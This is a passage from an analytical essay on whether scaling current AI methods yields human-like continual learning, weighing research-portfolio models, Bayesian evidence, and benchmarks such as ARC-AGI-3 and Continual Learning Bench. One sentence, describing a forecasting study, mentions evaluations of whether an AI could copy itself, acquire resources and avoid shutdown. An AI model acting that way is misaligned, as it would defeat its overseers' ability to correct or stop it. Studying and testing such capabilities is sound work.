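| 6 and 4 | 97.0% | 11.5% | 7.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 96.9% | 13.6% | 5.8% |

If all ten teams work on A, the tenth adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. It would add 15 points by working on B instead. The best split is six teams on A and four on B, even if everyone agrees that A is more likely to work. The four teams on B don't have to believe in it.

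This example assumes that dividing the teams costs nothing except some effort on A. Kitcher also considers two theories, one of which is true, where divided effort leaves the true theory less developed. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the leading theory and its rival. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. Let u₂ be the smaller gain from testing both and settling the question, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing the community is better if

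p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

If p is 0.75 and u₂ is 80% of u₁, the community should divide as long as the leading theory's probability is below 80%. So people who are almost certain the current approach is enough, as Amodei is, can reasonably concentrate on it. People who think the odds are closer to even, as Hassabis does about whether big ideas are missing, have good reason to fund alternatives.

### What ambition does to the split

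If each team chose the method more likely to work, all ten would choose A. Kitcher suggests that scientists with less noble motives might do better. Suppose they care only about the prize. When everyone is on A, a team can more than double its chance of winning by moving to B alone. Teams keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B. A team on B then has an 8.75% chance of the prize and would have 8.72% if it went back to A, so it stays. With this split, the community's chance of success is about 96%, very close to the best possible.

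Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, even if somebody else worked just as hard and was only days behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule helps to spread scientists across research programmes in a way that benefits society, since each scientist in a crowded programme has a smaller chance of being first.

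However, this good result depends on what the losing teams get. Stein (2021), working with Ryan Hill, studied races in structural biology and found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. Suppose every team in the example that solves the problem gets at least 80% of the full credit, even if it isn't first. A team on A can then expect at least 28% of the full credit (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8), however many others work on A, while a team on B can expect at most 15%. All ten teams therefore choose A, and the community's chance of success falls back to 70%. AI companies may be in this position, since a company that copies a rival's method within months can keep much of its business, and it could copy B without having worked on it.

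The split can also fail when a method needs a minimum effort to work. If B needed at least three teams, a team that moved there alone would gain nothing, so nobody would move, even though all three would gain by moving together. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A well-funded startup with a single idea does something similar.

Credit doesn't always go to the right person, either. Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that no central body awards it. Individual scientists credit whoever they associate with a discovery, which favours well-connected people. The checkerboard model of segregation is known as the Schelling model, after the economist Thomas Schelling, but James Sakoda published one first, and Schelling's version was a special case of one of Sakoda's. If teams on B expected only half the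 usual credit because few people would notice their work, only one team would stay on B, and the chance of success would be 85%.

The number of teams can also be misleading. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, which makes the economic case for parallel projects, notes that similar projects have highly correlated risks. If six teams on A used the same data, chips and software and all succeeded or failed together, their combined chance of success would be 35%, the same as for one team. Several companies scaling up the current approach may therefore be making fewer separate attempts than there are companies.

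### How sharing results can mislead a community

In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. About 30 years later, experiments by Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea, and the two won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

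*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses simulations to study how this kind of mistake spreads. Each simulated scientist chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. The scientists use whichever method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If they all return to the established method, nobody tests the new one any more, so they can't discover their mistake. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse method.

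Suppose the established method succeeds 50% of the time and the new method succeeds 60% of the time, but a research group thinks the new method's rate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. The group tries the new method ten times and gets four successes. By Bayes's rule, its confidence that the new method is better falls from 50% to 31%, so it goes back to the old one. A group would get four or fewer successes by bad luck about 17% of the time. If an unlucky group publishes first and everyone else follows it, the whole community loses the better method.

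If three groups each run ten trials before hearing from the others, all three get four or fewer successes only about 0.5% of the time (0.166 × 0.166 × 0.166). If they instead pooled their 30 trials and made one decision, they would wrongly reject the new method about 10% of the time. When the groups work separately, usually at least one continues with the new method and produces evidence that can later persuade the others. The disadvantage is that 42% of the time at least one group gets the misleading result and wastes effort on the worse method until it hears from another group.

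*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and methods that perform almost equally well. Zollman had compared methods that succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. In the 2016 preprint by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, six researchers connected in a ring had an advantage of only about two percentage points over a fully connected group when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and effectively no advantage at 53%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while rings always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

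The 60% example therefore shows how a community can go wrong, but not that this happens often. It depends on groups giving up after ten trials. If each group ran 100 trials, it would get a misleading result less than 2% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend collecting more data, or sometimes testing the method that looks worse, rather than restricting communication. They also cite simulations in which some participants push a conclusion regardless of the evidence. Well-connected communities did better in these simulations because honest researchers had more evidence to set against the biased reports.

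Leading AI companies meet some of the conditions for Zollman's effect. There are few of them, each can afford only a few very large training runs, and nobody knows in advance how much better an alternative method would be. A widely read report of failure could therefore lead others to give up on a method too early. DeepSeek's report that it had little success with grading individual steps of reasoning might have had this effect. But these companies also have products to sell, which makes them resemble the biased participants and strengthens the case for publishing results.

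Researchers can preserve different approaches without keeping results secret. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own sometimes did better than groups whose members always copied the best one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many successful ways of solving problems in groups work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while before the group agrees. An AI company could do this openly by guaranteeing an unpopular project a few years of computing power.

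### What agreement among AI researchers is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the current approach is enough, then hears ten researchers say that it is. If each researcher is right 60% of the time and reached the opinion independently, each opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After ten, the probability is 98%. If all ten drew the same conclusion from the same benchmark results, it is only 60%. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same chatbots and often trained in the same laboratories, so their agreement is usually much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

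People also choose where to work partly by what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly divided on whether scaling will work. If believers are ten times as likely to join a company that scales up models, about 91% of its researchers will be believers, whether or not they are right. The researchers who remain outside will be more sceptical than the field as a whole. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents worked in universities, so selection probably raised that figure, but it is unlikely to explain all of the scepticism.

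Company researchers know more than outsiders about unpublished models, which is a reason to take their views seriously. If several companies privately ran different experiments and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than if they had all relied on the same public results. But outsiders can't tell which happened, and companies can choose what to announce. If ten companies each tested a useless method that had a 10% chance of appearing to work by luck, there would be a 65% chance that it appeared to work for at least one of them, and outsiders might hear only about that result.

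Financial interests affect both sides, so statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hassabis runs a company that has spent heavily on current methods, so his doubts about whether they are complete are more informative than the same doubts from a startup selling an alternative.

Dissent can also be misleading. Investors have put $23 billion into neolabs, but that doesn't mean most of them expect the current approach to fail. A startup with a 5% chance of returning a hundred times a fund's investment is a good bet, even though the fund should expect to lose its money. By Kitcher's argument, some researchers should work on alternatives even if everyone agrees that scaling is more likely to work. Their choice of project is therefore weaker evidence about scaling than the odds they would give in private.

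### Whether debate changes minds

Experts don't seem to persuade one another easily about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. They debated for months and could earn money for persuading others. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

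In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups, and neither moved much towards the other during the study.

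Both studies were about catastrophe over most of a century. A dispute about whether a model can learn bookkeeping in six months should be easier to settle, because people could test the model. But the 2024 study suggests that people can keep disagreeing even after they have heard the other side's arguments.

Surveys suggest that results persuade people more than debates do. AI Impacts, a research project, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two surveys had partly different respondents, and the answers also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the 2023 median was 2116. Patel also came to think more highly of models' ability to choose podcast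 clips after using newer ones, though he still disagreed with Amodei about whether they could learn the job.

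## What observations would show which view is right

Results seem to change researchers' minds about AI more than debates do, but many results shouldn't change anyone's mind, because both sides expected them. For example, models improved on most published tests during 2026. People who think the current approach is enough expected this, and so did Sutskever, who thinks it isn't.

### How much a result should count

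A result supports a view only if that view made it more probable than the rival views did. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two views. If their own favourite gave a result a probability of 0.8 and the rival gave it 0.2, seeing the result should raise their confidence to 80%. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, it should rise only to about 55%. For a starting confidence p and probabilities a and b, the rule is

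new confidence = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

The same calculation works for three views. Suppose someone thinks the sufficiency, extension and replacement views are equally likely, then sees a pretrained model learn an unfamiliar game as fast as a person. If the probability of this result is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 under the three views, their confidence in each should become 47%, 40% and 13%. Confidence in the replacement view falls from 33% to 13%, but the other two remain almost equally likely. Distinguishing between those two would require knowing how the developer built the model, which companies often keep secret.

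Benchmark gains, like researchers' opinions, are easy to count more than once as evidence. Suppose ten benchmark scores rise, and each gain had a probability of 0.6 if one view is right and 0.5 if the other is. If the gains were independent, they would raise confidence in the first view from 50% to 86%. If all ten scores rose because one new model reasons better, the gains count as one result, and confidence should rise only to about 55%. Benchmark scores usually do rise together, which is why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of them in one index.

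The table lists six signals that could help show which view is right, with readings as of early December 2026. Few researchers have stated predictions this precisely, so the predictions in the three middle columns are reconstructions.

| Signal | Sufficiency view | Extension view | Replacement view | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in unfamiliar environments | Models with fixed weights match people | Models match people after developers add better memory or weight updates | Pretrained models stay well behind people | A model with fixed weights matched people on puzzle games |
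| Gains over weeks of deployment | Longer contexts and better notes keep adding gains | Gains level off until experience goes into the weights | Gains level off even then | No public test lasts weeks; in a shorter one, the best system made a quarter of the possible gain |
| Data needed per new skill | Falls towards the human level with each generation | Falls sharply after a new method | Stays far above the human level in unfamiliar work | Human level for moves in puzzle games; unknown for jobs |
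| Transfer to untrained tasks | Grows as training covers more kinds of work | Grows, but stays uneven without a new idea | Stays close to what training covered | Large reported gain in robot control; uneven results on new puzzles |
| Returns to scale | Loss and speed of learning both improve | Loss improves more than speed of learning | Loss improves while speed of learning stalls | Loss fell steeply in 2026; no public series for speed of learning |
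| Source of a breakthrough | Frontier companies, through routine work | Frontier companies, or outsiders whose idea they add | Probably outsiders, with little use of pretrained language models | None yet for lasting learning |

### What ARC-AGI-3 found

The clearest of these readings comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, work out what each one does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to human-level learning, but it doesn't include keeping the skill.

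According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1%. The best score was 0.37% at launch, and a revision the next month put the best at 0.5%. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, with more weight on later levels. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. So a total of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games.

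Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. No later model appears to have beaten either score.

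The standard harness lets a model keep the notes it writes during a game. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. At the highest reasoning setting, switching harnesses alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. TNW also admits that it, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses.

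Sol had improved in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning between moves instead of discarding it after each one. In one game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. (The tripling in the title doesn't match a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, so OpenAI may have compared scores on a different set of games.)

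Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses, so all its learning about a game happened in context, much of it in reasoning that its notes didn't capture. With the standard harness, it lost that reasoning and had to rely on its notes. The result is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn something unfamiliar within one session. It is less encouraging about months of work, because the full reasoning would eventually become too long to keep and the model would depend more on summaries and notes.

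Astra also learned from little practice. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

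The main reason for doubt is that developers could have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's leap with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

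This doubt makes the result weaker evidence for the sufficiency view. Suppose a supporter of the sufficiency view would have given a 60% chance that a pretrained model would match people on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and a supporter of the replacement view 15%. Astra's result would then raise the probability of the sufficiency view from 50% to 80%. But if practice on similar games can produce such a score without any general ability to learn, the replacement supporter's figure should have been higher. If it were 40%, the result would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%.

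Harnesses raise a similar question. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, against 30.16% officially. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's designers knew, but still scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the test.

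ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most jobs. They also don't test whether a model plays its fiftieth game better than its first, because its notes last only for one game.

### Whether the tenth task goes better than the first

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for improvement of this kind. (CL-bench is a different benchmark, in which models learn from documents.) An agent works through a sequence of related tasks in one of six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one test, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns,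 so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every task. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score after resets) / (maximum score − score after resets)

If a system averages 0.4 after resets and 0.6 with experience, and the maximum is 1, it has improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, so its gain is 33%. A very capable model that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

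The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with its own notes, though it did as well with an automatic memory system called Mem0 as with the full history. The lower gains from notes agree with the ARC-AGI-3 result that models learn more from a full record than from their own notes. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet, gained only 19.5%, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that size doesn't help.

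Asawa describes a typical failure in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). An agent forecasting sales of bed frames in New York learned that its estimate was too high, so it lowered the next one too far. It then went back to the original estimate instead of choosing something in between. Sutskever had described a coding model that similarly alternated between two bugs. In another task, the agent had to combine several medical studies, and around the fifteenth it dismissed relevant data as belonging to a different study, which didn't exist.

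The best system clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals, but hardly at all in poker, medical studies or work on a codebase. The codebase result may mean that the model failed to learn from earlier tasks or, as Amodei might argue, that rereading the code taught it as much as those tasks could.

These results slightly favour the extension view, since experience helped but models made poor use of it. The evidence is limited in several ways. The 25.4% is measured against a perfect score, which a person might not reach either, so it doesn't show how far models are behind people. The sequences contain only tens of tasks, the models date from before Opus 5 and Astra, and none of the systems changed its weights. Asawa would train models from scratch, teaching them to learn before giving them much knowledge, because he thinks today's methods produce something like a three-year-old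 who knows everything but can't learn anything new. His benchmark can't yet support that preference, because it hasn't been used to compare such a system with the others.

Newer models may take better notes. Anthropic reports that when it let models keep files between attempts at the card game Slay the Spire, the files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is one game and the company's own test, but it measures how much experience helps, which is what matters here. The sufficiency view would become much more probable if the gain on Asawa's benchmark kept rising with each generation of fixed-weight models and held up over thousands of tasks.

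### Untrained tasks and outside groups

One recent claim about transfer concerns robots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model scored 64.9% with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

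Patel had argued that an AI that learned as people do would have solved much of robotics without huge amounts of special data, so a gain like this should count against his view if it came from general training. But "explicit" is vague, and outsiders can't check what the training included. The score also doesn't show how much practice a new movement takes. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how many attempts Fable needs to do an unfamiliar task reliably, and how many a person needs when operating the same robot.

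Google has started to measure the opposite problem, capable models failing at easy things. Its *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions about text and pictures, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. They test whether models get such questions, and slight variations on them, right every time. Google says that frontier models have improved significantly over the last six months. Sutskever's argument began with failures of this kind, so their disappearance would weaken it. However, Google is inviting the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong, and developers could train on those. Scores would be informative if the questions were new and no developer had seen them.

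Small outside groups have produced impressive results too, mostly on narrow problems. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on grid puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the original ARC-AGI benchmark but only about 17% in the harder second version. Like the symbolic program by Case and Danger, it shows that a design suited to one kind of problem can save a great deal of computation, which is different from finding a general way to learn.

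Who makes a breakthrough is weak evidence for either view. The frontier companies have more computing power and researchers, so they might find a new principle first even if the replacement view is right, and they could buy or copy an outsider's. A more informative test would be to retrain a successful learner without language pretraining. If it still learned unfamiliar work quickly, that would favour the replacement view, whoever had built it.

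### Why rising scores don't settle the question

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds where its chance of success falls to 50%. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to around an hour for the best model. Even without acceleration, three more doublings would have brought it to a full working day by the end of 2026. The method stops working when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because too few are long enough to locate the 50% point.

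The choice of people matters more for this dispute. METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the project. When it compared outside contractors with the maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might therefore take a maintainer half an hour to two hours. Much of that difference comes from what people learn on the job. A horizon based on newcomers leaves that learning out, so a model could reach a horizon of a month and still be no better at the work in its second month than in its first.

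The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar limitation. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. When s(C − D) is 3, the expected score is 95%, and raising s(C − D) to 4 adds only three points. A benchmark therefore stops being useful once models score high on it, and Epoch has to keep adding harder ones. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that scores on any fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve because its easy and hard questions usually differ less than the designers think. This may partly explain why ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so suddenly.

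The benchmarks in the index usually give a model each problem separately, so the index can rise for years without showing whether models learn from one problem to the next. A rising index can also hide individual tests on which scores fall. Mowshowitz mentions an Anthropic test of research taste on which scores have been falling, especially for OpenAI's models, after a shortcut was removed. He suggests that the models' judgments of what good research is may simply differ from Anthropic's.

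Steady gains on either measure would only slightly favor the sufficiency view, because models would also keep improving at separate tasks if the other views were right. If compute kept growing tenfold and neither measure improved for two years, that would be strong evidence against the sufficiency view.

OpenAI notes that in-context learning arrived with GPT-3, so at least once a better predictor has also been a better learner. Pretraining loss could become a better signal if OpenAI also reported how many examples each model since then needs to reach a given standard at unfamiliar work. If that number fell along with the loss, it would support the sufficiency view, while no change would support the critics.

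### Companies that stall and still get rich

Revenue looks like a stricter test than benchmarks because customers pay for useful work. Patel has argued that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies would earn far more than they do if their models could replace those workers. Amodei told Patel in February that he found it hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

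Sutskever doesn't accept revenue as a test. When Patel asked whether stalled companies would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions, Sutskever said they would all look very similar but could still have stupendous revenue. He was less sure about profits, because the companies would have to work hard to distinguish themselves from one another.

His position is consistent, since a company could train its models in advance for accounting, coding and customer service and earn a lot of money even if they never learned on the job. But this makes his prediction hard to refute, because he can explain low revenue by saying the method is too weak, and high revenue by saying he expected it. Revenue would be better evidence if companies reported it by kind of work. If a company earned money from an AI that replaced an experienced employee and became more valuable to the customer over its first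 year without a new model, that would be difficult to explain without learning on the job.

Similarity between companies is easier to check, and in November 2026 the leading ones scored similarly on broad measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By Mowshowitz's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61, and Astra was level with Fable on the Epoch index. The differences were much larger on particular tests. For example, Fable's robot score was more than twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

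Similar scores across companies fit Sutskever's description, but companies that were advancing quickly and copying one another's successful methods would also have similar scores. The scores would be stronger evidence if learning also stalled for a long time. Profits may soon provide a little evidence, because Anthropic's sale of shares to the public will require it to publish regular accounts. Shrinking margins across the industry would fit Sutskever's description, but heavy spending on chips could also cause them.

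### Deadlines for changing one's mind

Independent evaluators could test how well a model learns an occupation left out of its training. They could give the work to the model and to new employees for six months, then compare how much each improved and how much help each needed.

Amodei gave even odds to his guess about the video editor, which has a deadline of February 2029. Missing that deadline would be only weak evidence against the sufficiency view. If the replacement view gives a 5% chance of success by then, a failure would lower the probability of the sufficiency view from 50% to about 34%. Amodei also put about 90% on reaching his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If he is equally confident that AI will learn a job in that time, failure by February 2036 would lower that probability to roughly 10%, and he should then give up the view. He should do so sooner if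 a competitor began updating its models' weights while they worked and those models kept improving for months when his company's did not.

Trying the extension view's proposed additions at full scale will take time, but ten years, the upper end of Patel's estimate, seems enough. If companies spent that long updating the weights of large pretrained models in several different ways, and the models still stopped improving after a few weeks on a job, it would be hard to argue that they needed only one more addition.

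Evidence against the replacement view could appear at any time. If a pretrained language model passed the six-month test with fixed weights, or with a modest addition such as nightly self-distillation, the view's supporters should concede that human-level learning didn't need a new principle. They could still argue that another method would be cheaper. Failures of their projects are harder to interpret. Sutskever's timeline is long enough that a disappointing model from Safe Superintelligence in 2028 wouldn't count against his view. He could make an earlier test possible by stating how many examples that model should need to learn some unfamiliar task, and how many its rivals would need.

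The record of earlier forecasts is short. The table leaves out Douglas's prediction for 2026, which seems to be failing.

| Forecast | Due | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, before March 2026: models will need more actions than people even when they finish the games | None given | Wrong by September |
| Alberto, mid-2026: on the current trend, models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 | End of 2026 | Right with OpenAI's context management; 62.7% with the standard harness |
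| Patel, December 2025: companies will release a first version of continual learning | End of 2026 | Apparently wrong, unless better notes count |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Strong results in mathematics, but nothing this broad |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Open |
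| Amodei, February 2026: even odds that a model learns an editor's job | February 2027 to February 2029 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025: someone builds a system that learns as well as a person | Late 2030 to late 2045 | Open |

Anthropic made its forecast in a submission to the White House on AI policy. Patel's tax forecast covers the whole job, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices, done as well as a competent manager could do it in a week.

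So far, people have tended to underestimate how fast test scores would rise and to expect lasting learning too early. With only a handful of cases this may be chance, but it suggests giving less weight to confident dates from either side. The tax forecast may be the most useful of the unresolved forecasts, because it comes due soon, it concerns ordinary work, and a small business owner could check the result. The result would be better evidence about learning if the owner also recorded whether the AI needed less help in its second year than in its first.
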